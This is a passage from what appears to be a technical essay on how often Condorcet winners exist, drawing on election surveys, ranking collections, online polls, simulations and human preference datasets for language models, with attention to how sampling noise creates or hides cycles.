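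The treatment of indifference might also explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. Barbaro and Kurella report that Desai and Kalandrakis examined 196 parliamentary elections and found that the vast majority had no strict Condorcet winner, although every election had at least one weak winner. The difference may come from how a majority is defined. In the Dutch survey, 376 of the 938 respondents (40%) preferred the VVD to GroenLinks, and 368 preferred GroenLinks to the VVD. If a win required more than half of all respondents, neither party would beat the other. NLHF in effect counts half of the indifferent people for each side, so the VVD would beat GroenLinks.

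Barbaro and Kurella argue that so many elections have a Condorcet winner because people mostly prefer parties close to their own political position. The distance between a respondent and a party on the left-right scale accounts for about half of the variation in ratings. The share rises to 83% when their statistical model also allows for differences between respondents and between elections, but the increase isn't evidence of a common axis.

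One axis is rarely enough to describe these preferences. The ratings have three underlying dimensions in 49% of elections and two in another 34%. The theorems about several issues don't rule out a Condorcet winner here, because these voters chose among only a handful of parties. In the Dutch example, about 80% of respondents still had single-peaked preferences.

Song tested longer lists, using 1,022 German surveys in which people rated an average of 10.6 individual politicians, and looked for cycles in every group of three. There were 206 cycles among 181,579 groups, including cases with ties, or about one in 881. Even if each cycle came from a different survey, the other 816 surveys, or 80%, would have no cycle and therefore at least a weak Condorcet winner. The true share of surveys with such a winner is probably well above 80%, since one survey can contain several cycles and a cycle below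 the top does not rule out a winner.

### Why older studies found more cycles

In 2014, Adrian Van Deemen reviewed earlier empirical work on the Condorcet paradox. By Song's count, the review covers 47 studies with a total of 265 elections between 1955 and 2010, and almost every study includes only a few elections. Van Deemen found the paradox in 25 of the 265 elections (9.4%) and concluded that its practical importance was still unsettled. William Gehrlein had reached a similar view in *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006), finding clear cases in real elections but no sign that they were widespread.

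Van Deemen's rate is more than ten times the 0.8% in Todd and Volić's data. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because researchers are more likely to write about a particular vote if they notice a cycle in it. If, for example, 15 of the 25 cases were published for this reason, leaving out those 15 elections would reduce the rate to 10 in 250, or 4%. Todd and Volić used whole collections of elections, whether or not the individual elections were unusual.

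Much of the older evidence also comes from legislatures, committees and associations. Eerik Lagerspetz studied ten presidential elections by Finland's electoral college, a body of a few hundred people, and found two or possibly three cycles. In a small body, chance can produce a cycle that would not occur in a large population with the same mix of tastes. Members may also be choosing between bills or amendments that combine several issues, without parties to narrow the options to one from each side.

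Historians often have to infer how each group in a legislature ranked the proposals, because the legislature may have voted on only some of the possible pairs and members may have voted strategically. Critics say William Riker's well-known examples depend on speculation about preferences. A wrong guess about one faction can make a cycle appear where there was none, or hide a real one.

Few of the older cases of likely cycles come from national elections. Barbaro and Kurella find only two such elections in the earlier literature, the Danish election of 1994 and the US election of 2016, but they consider this evidence too limited to show how often cycles happen.

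### Which prompts resemble an election

The recent counts are evidence that Condorcet winners are common when thousands of people choose among a few options and disagree mainly along one axis. The earlier question about tax policy would come close to this case if a model could give only five answers.

But even if one of those five wins, we wouldn't know whether one of 1,000 different essays defending the winning position beats all the others. The political data contain no lists that long, and parties have usually already narrowed down the candidates. Condorcet winners are already less common in everyday group decisions. Only 74% of the online polls in Todd and Volić's paper had one.

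## Ranking collections, online polls and simulations

Public elections seldom have more than a handful of serious candidates. To study longer lists, researchers use PrefLib, an online library of ranking data that Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh started in 2013. It includes rankings of films and types of sushi as well as political candidates. Before Boehmer and Schaar (2023) added to it, PrefLib held 701 elections, of which only 165 had ten or more options and not too many ties. Their own collection, described in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, has 7,582 elections. Condorcet winners are less common in it than in public elections, and most profiles in one of its data sets have none.

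### Races, charts and indicators as votes

In most of these elections, the votes are rankings taken from other data rather than ballots. In a Formula 1 season, each race is one vote that ranks the drivers by finishing time. In a month of Spotify charts for one country, each day's chart is one vote that ranks the songs. Other elections use rankings from the same moment, such as several media outlets' rankings of college football teams in one week. The city data rank 216 cities on 12 quality-of-life indicators, and each indicator is one vote.

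Many of the raw rankings are incomplete. For example, a song can be in one country's top 200 but not another's. Boehmer and Schaar deleted options and votes until every remaining vote ranked every remaining option. Every remaining comparison therefore comes from the original data, whereas filling the gaps would have added guesses. But the deletions shrink the daily Spotify charts from an average of 248 songs to 21. The remaining songs are presumably the ones that were popular almost everywhere, so the local hits on which countries differ most are gone.

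To compare 12 of their data sets, they drew 500 profiles from each. For each profile, they picked a cleaned election at random, then 15 of its options, then 30 of its votes with replacement. Of the resulting 6,000 profiles, 86% have a Condorcet winner, another 8% have only a weak one, and 6% have neither.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2023), the longer version of the paper, also reports how many of the 105 pairs of options two votes rank in opposite orders, on average. The table gives this as a percentage:

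| Profile | One vote | Pairs on which two votes disagree | Profiles with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate Fighting Championship, one year | a week's ranking | 4% | 100% |
| Spotify, one country and month | a day's chart | 8% | 98% |
| College football, one outlet and season | a week's ranking | 11% | 96% |
| College football, one week | an outlet's ranking | 14% | 97% |
| Tennis, one year | a week's ranking | 15% | 96% |
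| Spotify, one day | a country's chart | 31% | 92% |
| Universities, one year | a criterion | 31% | 95% |
| Formula 1, one race | a lap | 31% | 84% |
| Formula 1, one season | a race | 35% | 80% |
| Tour de France, one year | a stage | 36% | 75% |
| Countries, one year | a happiness indicator | 42% | 78% |
| Cities | a quality-of-life indicator | 47% | 37% |

The 86% figure is an average that weights every data set equally. Without the city data, it would be 90%. Weighting each data set by its number of cleaned elections would give about 94%, because more than half of those elections are football seasons.

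The two Spotify data sets come from the same charts. A Condorcet winner exists in 98% of profiles when the votes are charts from successive days in one country, and in 92% when they are charts from different countries on one day. Successive rankings tend to agree because they reflect the same information. This week's tennis ranking, for example, uses most of the same results as last week's. The five data sets at the top of the table are therefore weak evidence about people who each have their own tastes.

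### Agreement without a common axis

Only 79 of these 6,000 profiles (1.3%) are single-peaked, and 77 of those come from the fighters' rankings, where the votes are nearly identical. Making a typical profile single-peaked would require removing about 23 of its 30 votes. So a shared ordering of the options along a line, which may explain Condorcet winners in politics, can't explain them here. A shared scale of quality is a better explanation, because the strongest tennis players and football teams are near the top of almost every ranking.

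Film ratings give a similar result for elections with few candidates. Boehmer and Schaar cite work in which Mattei built elections with three or four candidates from Netflix users' ratings. They list it among the studies in which Condorcet winners nearly always exist, even though only 0.03% of these elections were single-peaked.

Voters also agree more about the top of the ranking than about the middle. In Boehmer and Schaar's profiles, the top eight places of two votes have 6.1 options in common on average, while two random rankings would have 4.3. The middle eight places have 5.3 in common. This favours a Condorcet winner, since voters can disagree about mediocre options without affecting which option beats all the others.

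Two data sets can therefore have the same overall disagreement but different rates of Condorcet winners. Rankings by university criteria and by Formula 1 laps both disagree on 31% of pairs, but 95% of the university profiles have a Condorcet winner, compared with 84% of the Formula 1 races. A few universities may lead on nearly every criterion, whereas the fastest drivers in a race often trade places from lap to lap.

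### Why the city rankings differ

All 500 city profiles come from the same 12 indicators, so the 37% applies to a single data set. It still shows what happens when each vote is based on one quality and the qualities conflict. For example, big cities tend to have good access to healthcare but also more pollution.

The 47% in the table understates how much the indicators disagree, because two votes in a profile use the same one of the 12 indicators with probability 1/12 and then agree completely. Two different indicators must therefore disagree on about 47% × 12/11 = 51% of pairs, slightly more than two random rankings would.

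Boehmer and Schaar compare each data set with some extreme patterns. In "antagonism", half the voters rank the options in one order and the other half in the reverse order. In "stratification", all voters prefer the same half of the options to the other half but agree on nothing else. The city data are the first known data set that is significantly closer to antagonism than to stratification. But two opposed camps can't produce a cycle. If one camp is larger, its favourite is the Condorcet winner, and if they are equal, every option ties with every other. When 30 votes are drawn at random from two equal camps, they split evenly 14% of the time. Since 35% of the city profiles don't even have a weak winner, the indicators must conflict on more than one dimension, as the readers in the earlier example did on length and technicality.

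Profiles built from several criteria can still have a Condorcet winner. The university and country profiles also use one criterion per vote, and most of them have a winner. If annotators each judged responses by a different quality, such as accuracy, brevity or warmth, the existence of a Condorcet winner would depend on whether the same responses tended to do well on all of those qualities.

### What one more vote would change

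Because thirty is even, options can tie, and the margins in these profiles are even numbers of votes, so every win is by at least two. Adding one more strict ranking can't undo such a win. A Condorcet winner therefore stays one, and a profile without even a weak winner, where every option loses to some rival, still has none. Only profiles with a weak winner but no Condorcet winner can change.

With 31 votes, the rate would therefore be between 86% and 94% overall, between 75% and 90% for the Tour de France, and between 37% and 65% for the cities. The upper limits would require the extra vote to break every tie favourably. This always happens if two options tie with each other and beat the rest. If a weak winner ties with an option that loses to a third option, the extra vote has to favour the weak winner.

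Under impartial culture, the formula used earlier gives about a 39% chance of a Condorcet winner for 15 options and many voters. The city rankings could therefore be almost as unlikely to have a winner as random rankings, even though they describe real cities.

Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes via Ehrhart Theory, Computer Simulations*, found that whether the number of voters is odd or even also affects how often another paradox occurs, in which removing losing options changes the winner. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, this can't happen when there is a Condorcet winner, because the winner still beats every other option that remains.

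If we include weak Condorcet winners, 94% of Boehmer and Schaar's profiles have a deterministic maximal lottery, though in 8% there may be other maximal lotteries too.

### The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner

Given ample and evenly spread comparisons, unregularized RLHF picks the option with the highest Borda score. Boehmer and Schaar find that when a profile has a Condorcet winner, this option also wins under Borda's rule 88% of the time. In the other 12% of these profiles, RLHF and NLHF would therefore choose different options.

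In both Formula 1 data sets the figure is only 77%. A driver who finishes first in 16 of 30 races and last in the other 14 beats each rival by 16 to 14, so she is the Condorcet winner. With 15 drivers, her Borda score is only 53%, and a rival who always finishes second or third would score much higher. Her bad races hurt her more under Borda's rule because it counts how many drivers finished ahead of her, while a majority comparison counts only whether that one rival did.

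### Fifteen options from a much longer list

The full lists often have many more than 15 entries. After cleaning, a football season has 157 teams on average. If we draw 15 of them at random, the best two are on average about ten places apart in the full ranking. In the full list the best two are adjacent, and the rankings may be much more evenly split on which is better. So the 96% for football seasons probably overstates how often one team would beat all 156 others.

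A Condorcet winner of the full list would also win in any sample that included it, but a sample of 15 from 157 includes it less than a tenth of the time. Most winners in these samples are therefore not winners of the full list. Similarly, a language model's response that beats 14 others from a batch may lose to many responses outside it.

### Online polls

The Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS) is a free website where anyone can set up a ranked poll. Todd and Volić analysed 22,309 of its polls, of which 16,425 (73.62%) have a Condorcet winner. About 99% of public elections have one.

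One difference is size. The polls with a winner average 33 ballots and nine options. Their number of ballots per option averages nearly seven, compared with 719 in the Scottish elections and 17,384 in the American ones. Todd and Volić don't give these averages for the polls without a winner, which may well have fewer ballots and more options.

A small number of voters doesn't necessarily make winners rarer. Under impartial culture, three voters produce one more often than a large electorate does. The difficulty is ties. If two options are equally popular in a large population, the probability that an even number of voters splits exactly in half is:

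| Voters | Probability of a tie |
|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 24.6% |
| 32 | 14.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 70,000 | 0.3% |

A single tie involving the leading option is enough to leave a poll without a strict winner. According to CIVS's *Conditions of data release*, the data include polls with as few as three voters, and voters can leave options unranked. A voter who leaves an option unranked may not count in comparisons involving it, so two options can tie even when the number of ballots is odd.

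CIVS also drops about 10% of ballots at random to protect privacy, which can turn a narrow win into a tie or break a tie. Because the dropped ballots are random, the released polls should resemble slightly smaller polls, and the effect on the overall rate is probably small.

Ties might explain part of the difference, but Todd and Volić don't distinguish them from cycles. In Boehmer and Schaar's data, 14% of profiles have no strict winner, including 8% that have a weak one. If the CIVS polls without a strict winner split in the same proportion, about 15% of all the polls would have only a weak winner and about 11% would have none. The true split could be very different, because Boehmer and Schaar's profiles all have 30 votes, while the polls vary in size and many must have an odd number of ballots.

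Long lists probably account for some of the rest. Under impartial culture, with eight to ten options and many voters, there is a Condorcet winner 51% to 59% of the time. CIVS polls average nine options, but many could have only three or four, for which the random figure is above 80%, so the comparison doesn't show that CIVS voters agree much more than random voters do. A breakdown by number of options would settle this.

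CIVS may also attract harder decisions, because a group that already agrees on where to eat doesn't need a poll, whereas a city has to hold its election even if everyone expects the same person to win. The polls also have no parties to narrow the list of options.

CIVS removes poll titles and option names for privacy, so we can't test whether some subjects produce winners more often than others. The release also marks some polls as tests, which often contain synthetic ballots. The 74% figure is therefore a useful sign that small groups often lack a strict winner, but we can't use it to identify which prompts would lack one.

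### How much a maximal lottery randomizes

When there is no Condorcet winner, the number of options in the lottery's support matters in practice, because a model that draws from three answers is much more predictable than one that draws from fifty.

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker measured this in simulated profiles. They used impartial anonymous culture, which considers only how many voters hold each ranking and makes every possible set of counts equally likely. With three voters and two options, for instance, the number who prefer $a$ can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/4. Under impartial culture, the probability that all three prefer $a$ is 1/8.

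The two models differ little when there are many options. Eleven options can be ranked in almost 40 million ways, so among a few hundred voters, two almost never have the same ranking under either model.

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker drew 100,000 profiles for each combination of 5, 11 or 21 options with 5, 51 or 501 voters. For 501 voters, the support of the C2 lottery, the version that uses the size of each majority, had these sizes:

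| Options | One in support | Three | Five | Seven or more | Average when it mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% | – | about 3.0 |
| 11 | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.5% | 0.3% | about 3.3 |
| 21 | 30.9% | 47.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% | about 3.7 |

With 21 options, the C2 lottery gives positive probability to an average of 2.87 options, and the C1 lottery, which uses only the winner of each pair, to 3.18. Excluding deterministic lotteries raises these averages to about 3.7 and 4.2. So even when voters have no tastes in common, mixed lotteries on average give no probability to most of the 21 options.

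The number of voters makes less difference. With 21 options, 41.7% of profiles have a Condorcet winner when there are five voters, compared with 30.9% when there are 501. Mixed supports still most often contain three options.

Support size treats an option with a probability of 1% like one with 60%. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker therefore also measured Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a draw is:

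$$H(p) = -\sum_{x} p(x)\,\log_m p(x),$$

where $m$ is the number of options and the sum covers those in the support. It is 0 for a deterministic lottery and 1 for a lottery that gives every option the same probability. In the cycle of five annotators, the C1 lottery has an entropy of 1 and the C2 lottery about 0.87.

In the simulations, the C2 lottery has significantly lower entropy on average than the C1 lottery, and the difference grows with the number of voters or options. It has fewer options in its support and can give them unequal probabilities where the C1 lottery would give them equal ones. NLHF corresponds to the C2 version, so its answers would be more predictable than the number of possible answers suggests.

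Real cycles are too rare for a similar table, but the two known cases from US elections are consistent with the simulations. The lottery for the Oakland school board election has an entropy of about 0.72. In the Minneapolis council race, Todd and Volić's margins within the top cycle are 225, 73 and 15 votes, so the formula for three-option cycles gives Robin Wonsley Worlobah 72%, Yusra Arab 23% and Cam Gordon 5%. In both elections, the lottery divides the probability among three candidates and gives one of them about two thirds or more.

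No such evidence exists for long lists. Boehmer and Schaar tested five voting rules on their profiles but not maximal lotteries, and the simulations stop at 21 options. The average support size grows slowly between 5 and 21 options, but extending that trend to 1,000 responses would be a guess. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker expect less randomization in practice than in their simulations, and most of Boehmer and Schaar's data sets support this expectation. The city rankings show that exceptions can occur when the criteria conflict strongly enough.

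### Rates by length, size and subject

Boehmer and Schaar's profiles all have the same number of options and the same number of votes, so differences between their data sets must come from the rankings. In the simulations, only the number of options changes between the two rows below. Public elections and online polls differ in number of options, number of votes and subject, and no study separates these effects.

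| Rankings | Options | Voters or votes | With a Condorcet winner | Can the studies explain the rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public elections in three countries | 5 to 7 on average | 5,125 to 70,794 on average | 99% | Partly: ties are rare and parties narrow the list, but the size of each effect is unknown |
| Weekly sports rankings and monthly song charts | 15 | 30 | 96% to 100% | Yes: the votes are very similar |
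| Races, daily song charts and university criteria | 15 | 30 | 75% to 95% | Partly: disagreement and ties explain some of the range |
| Country indicators | 15 | 30 | 78% | Partly: the indicators disagree often, but less than those for cities |
| City indicators | 15 | 30 | 37% | Mostly: the indicators conflict, and many options tie |
| CIVS polls | 9 on average in polls with a winner | 33 on average in polls with a winner | 74% | No: ties, length and subject are mixed together |
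| Simulated profiles | 5 | 501 | 75% | Yes: the model has no shared preferences |
| Simulated profiles | 21 | 501 | 31% | Yes: only the longer list differs from the row above |

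## How small samples create and hide Condorcet winners

In most of the data so far, each voter, race or indicator ranks all or most of the options. Developers who compare model responses usually collect labels that each cover a single pair of responses, and a pair may have only one label or none. The majority among the few people who labelled a pair can differ from the majority in the population. A count of Condorcet winners can therefore be too low if chance reverses one of a true winner's victories, or too high if chance breaks a cycle.

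### Pure noise

Suppose a fair coin decides every pair independently. An option must win $n-1$ tosses to beat all the others, which has probability $1/2^{n-1}$. At most one option can do so, which means that the probability of a Condorcet winner is the sum of the $n$ options' separate probabilities, a step that *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) also uses:

$$\frac{n}{2^{\,n-1}}.$$

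If each pair of options gets one label, decided by an independent fair coin flip, the chance of a Condorcet winner is 75% for three options, 50% for four, 31% for five and about 2% for ten. So if only 2% of prompts with ten responses have a winner, there may simply be too few labels.

A small sample often lacks a Condorcet winner even when the population has one. Suppose ten responses have a true order, and in each pair 60% of the population prefers the better response. With one independent label per pair, about 3% of samples have a Condorcet winner, and only 1% have the true winner. With 101 labels per pair, 84% have a Condorcet winner.

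Longer lists need more reliable comparisons. If the sample majority is wrong for 1% of pairs, independently, the best of 1,000 responses has only a 0.004% chance of beating all 999 rivals. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* proves a related result for ordered options, where the weaker option wins each comparison with the same probability. If that probability falls more slowly than $1/n$ as the number of options $n$ grows, the top cycle almost always contains every option. A sample can therefore put every response in the top cycle even when the population's top cycle contains only one.

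### Three responses with a true winner

Now take three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, in order of quality, where 60% of people again prefer the better one in each pair. Let $q$ be the probability that the sample majority is right about a pair. The sample has the true winner if it is right about both of $a$'s comparisons, which has probability $q^2$. A cycle appears if the sample is wrong only about $a$ and $c$, or right only about $a$ and $c$:

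$$q^2(1-q) + (1-q)^2 q = q(1-q).$$

The remaining probability, $1-q$, is the chance that the wrong response wins. With one label per pair, $q$ is 0.6. With more labels, the binomial distribution gives:

| Labels per pair | True winner | Wrong winner | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 5 | 47% | 32% | 22% |
| 21 | 68% | 17% | 14% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

The population always has a Condorcet winner, but with five labels per pair, only 78% of samples have one, barely more than the 75% expected if every label were a coin toss. In about two fifths of the samples that have a winner, it differs from the population's winner.

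Sampling can also hide a real cycle. In the earlier example of three groups with different scores, 52.7% of the population prefers each response to the next in the cycle. Yet 74% of samples with five labels per pair have a Condorcet winner, as do 62% of samples with 101 labels per pair. At five labels per pair, the observed rate would therefore be 74% if every prompt had this cycle and 78% if every prompt had a winner like the one above. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the observed rate is about 4 percentage points, too large to tell the two cases apart.

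Larger majorities are easier to detect. If each majority in the cycle is two thirds, half the samples with five labels per pair have a Condorcet winner, but almost none of the samples with 101 labels per pair do.

### Winners with narrow leads

Much of the statistical work on this problem comes from research on dueling bandits, a machine-learning problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and observes a noisy comparison between them. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) notes that a Condorcet winner with narrow majorities is easy to misidentify from a small sample. In its example, 51% of people prefer option $c$ to each of the others, while everyone prefers option $b$ to every option except $c$, so $c$ is the Condorcet winner but $b$ has the highest Borda score.

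Suppose there are ten options and 101 independent labels for each pair. The true winner, $c$, beats all nine rivals in fewer than 1% of samples. In 42% of samples, $b$ beats $c$ by chance and becomes the Condorcet winner. The other 57% have no Condorcet winner.

### Complete rankings from the same annotators

When the same annotators rank all the options, the results for different pairs are correlated, as they are under impartial culture. This correlation makes a Condorcet winner much more likely when there are many options. With ten options, random rankings from many voters give a Condorcet winner 51% of the time, compared with 2% when an independent coin toss decides each pair.

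Harrison-Trainor proves more generally that, for large electorates under impartial culture, a table of margins is less likely to occur the more cyclic it is. Any such table is the sum of a part made up of differences between the options' scores and a part that contains only cycles. The correlation of one third derived earlier implies that the score part has $n+1$ times the variance of the cyclic part in any given direction. If the margins came from independent coin tosses instead, the variances would be equal.

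Rankings produce fewer cycles, but they don't necessarily identify the right winner more often than they produce a wrong one. Suppose 20% of annotators rank three responses $a$–$b$–$c$ and the rest rank them at random. The better response then has 60% support in every pair, as before. Three complete rankings contain nine pairwise judgments, the same number as three separate labels for each pair:

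| Nine judgments | True winner | Wrong winner | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate labels** | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| **Three complete rankings** | 50% | 45% | 5% |

With rankings, 95% of samples have a Condorcet winner, compared with 77% with separate labels. The underlying majorities are the same in both cases, so a difference this large between two data sets could come entirely from how researchers collected the judgments.

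### Samples from real electorates

Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, tested how well samples represent the majority preferences of real voters. They treated eight election surveys from the United States, Germany and France as populations, each with three candidates or parties. From each survey they drew 10,000 samples of each size, with replacement, and kept each respondent's whole ranking together. They repeated this for six groups of French voters. Some of the results were:

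| Population | People in sample | Same winner as the survey | Cyclic majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1996 | 5 | 63% | 3% |
| United States, 1996 | 20 | 86% | under 1% |
| United States, 1996 | 50 | 96% | none |
| Germany, 1976 | 3 | 46% | 2% |
| Germany, 1976 | 500 | 66% | about 0% |
| Germany, 1976 | 2,000 | 81% | about 0% |
| French Communists, 1988 | 3 | over 99% | none |

The samples rarely had cycles but often had the wrong winner. Regenwetter and colleagues found that a sample was always more likely to misrepresent the population's majority preferences than to produce a cycle. They conclude that misrepresentation is the greater danger when researchers infer an electorate's preferences from limited data.

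The smallest margin explains most of the difference between populations. In the German survey, the Social Democrats led the Christian Democrats by only 2 percentage points. By a simple normal approximation, a sample of 2,000 people has an 81% chance of showing the Social Democrats ahead, the same as in the simulation. In the American survey, the smallest margin was 14 points. Tsetlin and Regenwetter (2003) give upper and lower bounds on such probabilities in *On the probabilities of correct or incorrect majority preference relations*, and also study the problem with Bayesian methods.

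So even if 99% of samples have a Condorcet winner, many of those winners may be wrong. This matters more for predicting which response the NLHF equilibrium would be than for estimating how often it is a single response.

### Testing for a Condorcet winner

Most dueling-bandit research assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, as *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes. In *Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits* (2021), Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues point out that an algorithm relying on this assumption may name a winner when there is none. They also criticise earlier researchers for concluding from the data, without a statistical test, that some applications have no winner.

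Their own algorithm can return either a winner or the verdict that none exists. It collects labels for a pair until one option's lead, in labels, exceeds

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big((1-\gamma')/\gamma'\big)}{\ln\big((\tfrac12+h)/(\tfrac12-h)\big)} \right\rceil .$$

Here $\gamma'$ is the acceptable probability of error for one pair, and the method assumes that every true share is more than $h$ away from one half. The algorithm names an option the winner once it has beaten every other option, and reports that there is no winner once every option has lost to at least one other.

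For ten options and an overall error rate of 5%, $\gamma'$ is 0.5%, which is the 5% divided by the number of options. Dividing by the 45 pairs is unnecessary because a false winner must appear to beat every rival, including at least one that it doesn't really beat. The probability of naming any particular false winner is therefore at most the probability of an error on a single pair, and there are at most ten possible false winners.

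If $h$ is 5 percentage points, an option needs a lead of 28 labels, which takes about 280 labels when its true share is 55%. If $h$ is 1 point, it needs a lead of 134, which takes about 6,600 labels when its true share is 51%. With a well-chosen order of comparisons, the algorithm needs to compare at most 15 of the 45 pairs.

A claim that a response is the Condorcet winner is only as strong as the evidence that it beats its closest rival. Five labels per pair can't establish a winner among ten responses at this standard, because all five would favor a given response 3% of the time even if people were evenly divided. It would take at least eight labels per pair, all favoring the winner.

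Researchers should report an interval for each margin, especially the closest ones. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) describes a cycle among three image-generation models with majorities of 52%, 52% and 51%. A 95% interval around 52% excludes 50% only with about 2,400 labels, and an interval around 51% needs about 9,600. With fewer labels, the apparent cycle could easily be noise.

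### When the data can't decide

If people are evenly divided on a pair, Haddenhorst and colleagues' algorithm picks a side at random, because one response's lead eventually passes the threshold by chance. Their assumption about $h$ excludes exact ties, but real responses may be almost equally good. A researcher can instead limit the number of labels and call a prompt undetermined if the labels don't establish whether it has a Condorcet winner.

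These verdicts give a range for the true rate. If 20 of 100 prompts have an established winner, 5 are shown to have none and 75 are undetermined, then between 20% and 95% have a winner, if the tests are correct. Counting apparent winners might give 78%, but that single figure would hide the uncertainty from the 75 undetermined prompts.

Assuming that a Condorcet winner exists would settle many of the undetermined prompts without showing that they have one. Suppose $a$ leads $b$ by 50.5% to 49.5% in the sample, while $a$ clearly beats $c$ and $c$ clearly beats $b$. Since $b$ and $c$ each lose to another option, $a$ must be the winner if there is one. But the sample is too close to rule out that $b$ beats $a$, which would create a cycle with no winner. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* observes that comparisons among the losing options, such as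 $c$ against $b$, can be informative when one of them nearly ties with the winner.

One of the stopping rules that Gharat and colleagues use compares how well the data fit the hypothesis that one option is best with how well they fit the hypothesis that another is. With enough evidence that $b$ and $c$ each lose a comparison, the rule selects $a$ as the winner even if the comparison between $a$ and $b$ remains close. But if the population slightly prefers $b$ to $a$, there is a cycle and no winner. Their other rule avoids this problem by requiring the lower end of the interval for each of the winner's comparisons to be above one half.

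### Comparing the data with a model without cycles

Even if most individual prompts are undetermined, a large collection can provide evidence of cycles. A researcher can fit a model without cycles, such as Bradley–Terry, and use it to simulate data with as many labels per pair as the real data. If Condorcet winners are much less common in the real data than in the simulated data, sampling error under that model can't explain the difference.

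Suppose three responses are compared using the same odd number of independent labels for each pair. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the sample majority is at least as likely to be correct for the best and worst responses as for either of the other pairs. Let $q$ be the higher of those other two pairs' probabilities of a correct majority. A cycle then has probability at most $q(1-q)$, which is never above 25%. If clearly more than a quarter of a large collection of prompts have cycles, some of their preferences don't follow the model.

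This still doesn't prove that the population has cycles. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) constructs populations that have a Condorcet winner but whose samples contain cycles almost half the time. For example, if 50.2% of people rank three options $a$–$b$–$c$, 24.9% rank them $b$–$c$–$a$ and 24.9% rank them $c$–$a$–$b$, then $a$ is the Condorcet winner, but only 50.2% prefer it to $c$. In a sample of 1,001 people, $c$ beats $a$ about 45% of the time, which nearly always creates a cycle. A maximal lottery computed from a sample with a cycle would mix all three options, whereas the population's maximal lottery would always choose $a$.

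Tsetlin and colleagues also prove that with three options, the probability of a cycle tends to zero as the sample grows, unless the population itself has a cycle or all three pairs are tied. In this example, a million people would make cycles extremely rare. When a data set has too many cycles for the Bradley–Terry model, researchers should therefore check whether every majority in those cycles is clearly above one half. If one is close to a tie, the prompt may still have a Condorcet winner.

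The simulation can also mislead if the model fits noise in the labels. A response that wins all five of its labels against each rival gets an infinite Bradley–Terry score, although a slight preference could have produced the same result. Simulations based on such extreme scores contain too few cycles, which makes the real data look more cyclic than they are. One can reduce this problem by estimating how widely scores vary across all prompts and drawing new scores from that distribution. If annotators each labelled several pairs, the simulation should also preserve the correlation between one person's answers.

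## Human comparisons of language-model outputs

No one appears to have published a count of how often human majorities produce a Condorcet winner among several responses to one prompt. Developers have collected hundreds of thousands of human comparisons, mostly to train reward models. A reward model can learn from one annotator's choice between two responses for each prompt, because it pools choices across many prompts. To find a Condorcet winner, researchers need at least three responses to the same prompt and several people's judgments on each pair.

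### What the main data sets contain

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For OpenAI's summarization data (2020), labellers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The 1,500 participants in PRISM (2024) wrote their own prompts and rated responses from up to four models. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 (2024) and HelpSteer3 (2025) and the Allen Institute for AI's MultiPref (2024), several people judged the same two responses. In Meta's Community Alignment (2025), people in five countries chose the best of four responses.

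| Data set | Responses to one prompt | People judging the same responses | What it can show about majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 1 | Nothing |
| OpenAI summaries | 2 per comparison, with several comparisons for some posts | Usually 1 | Almost nothing |
| PRISM | Up to 4 in the opening turn | 1 | Nothing |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | 2 | 3 to 5 | The majority on one pair |
| MultiPref | About two pairs | 4 | The majorities on about two pairs |
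| Community Alignment | 4 | At least 10 for more than 2,500 prompts | Some winners, but no cycles |

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 have only two responses per prompt, so one beats the other unless they tie, and there can't be a cycle. PRISM has enough responses per prompt for a cycle, but only one person judges each prompt, and one person's ratings always give a consistent order.

MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons for 5,323 prompts, or just under two per prompt. Two comparisons can show which of three responses is the winner if one response wins both, but they can't show a cycle, which takes three comparisons. Anyone counting winners and cycles in MultiPref would therefore find some winners and no cycles, whatever the annotators' real preferences were. The four annotators can also split two against two on a comparison.

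Community Alignment comes closest. If ten people choose their favourite from the same four responses, a response with at least six first choices beats each of the other three, however those people would rank the rest. Counting the prompts with such a response would give a minimum for the share of prompts that have a Condorcet winner among the people asked. Some of these winners would be due to chance, because even if all four responses were equally popular, one of them would get six or more first choices 8% of the time.

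The count would also miss Condorcet winners that are mostly second choices, as Nick Begich was in Alaska. If the first choices split four, three, two and one, there could be a Condorcet winner or a cycle, and we would need the rest of each person's ranking to know which.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that developers often filter out or downweight items on which annotators disagree strongly. The remaining prompts would have clearer majorities than the full set, so a count based on them would probably overestimate how often a Condorcet winner exists.

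### The best model in seven comparisons

There is much more evidence about whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Pooling the votes over all prompts gives, for each pair of models, the share of visitors who prefer one to the other.

Gharat and colleagues looked for Condorcet winners in seven sets of such comparisons. Three are public collections: an early release of Chatbot Arena votes, and votes on generated images and videos collected by the research group TIGER-Lab. The other four come from later Chatbot Arena results. All seven have a Condorcet winner:

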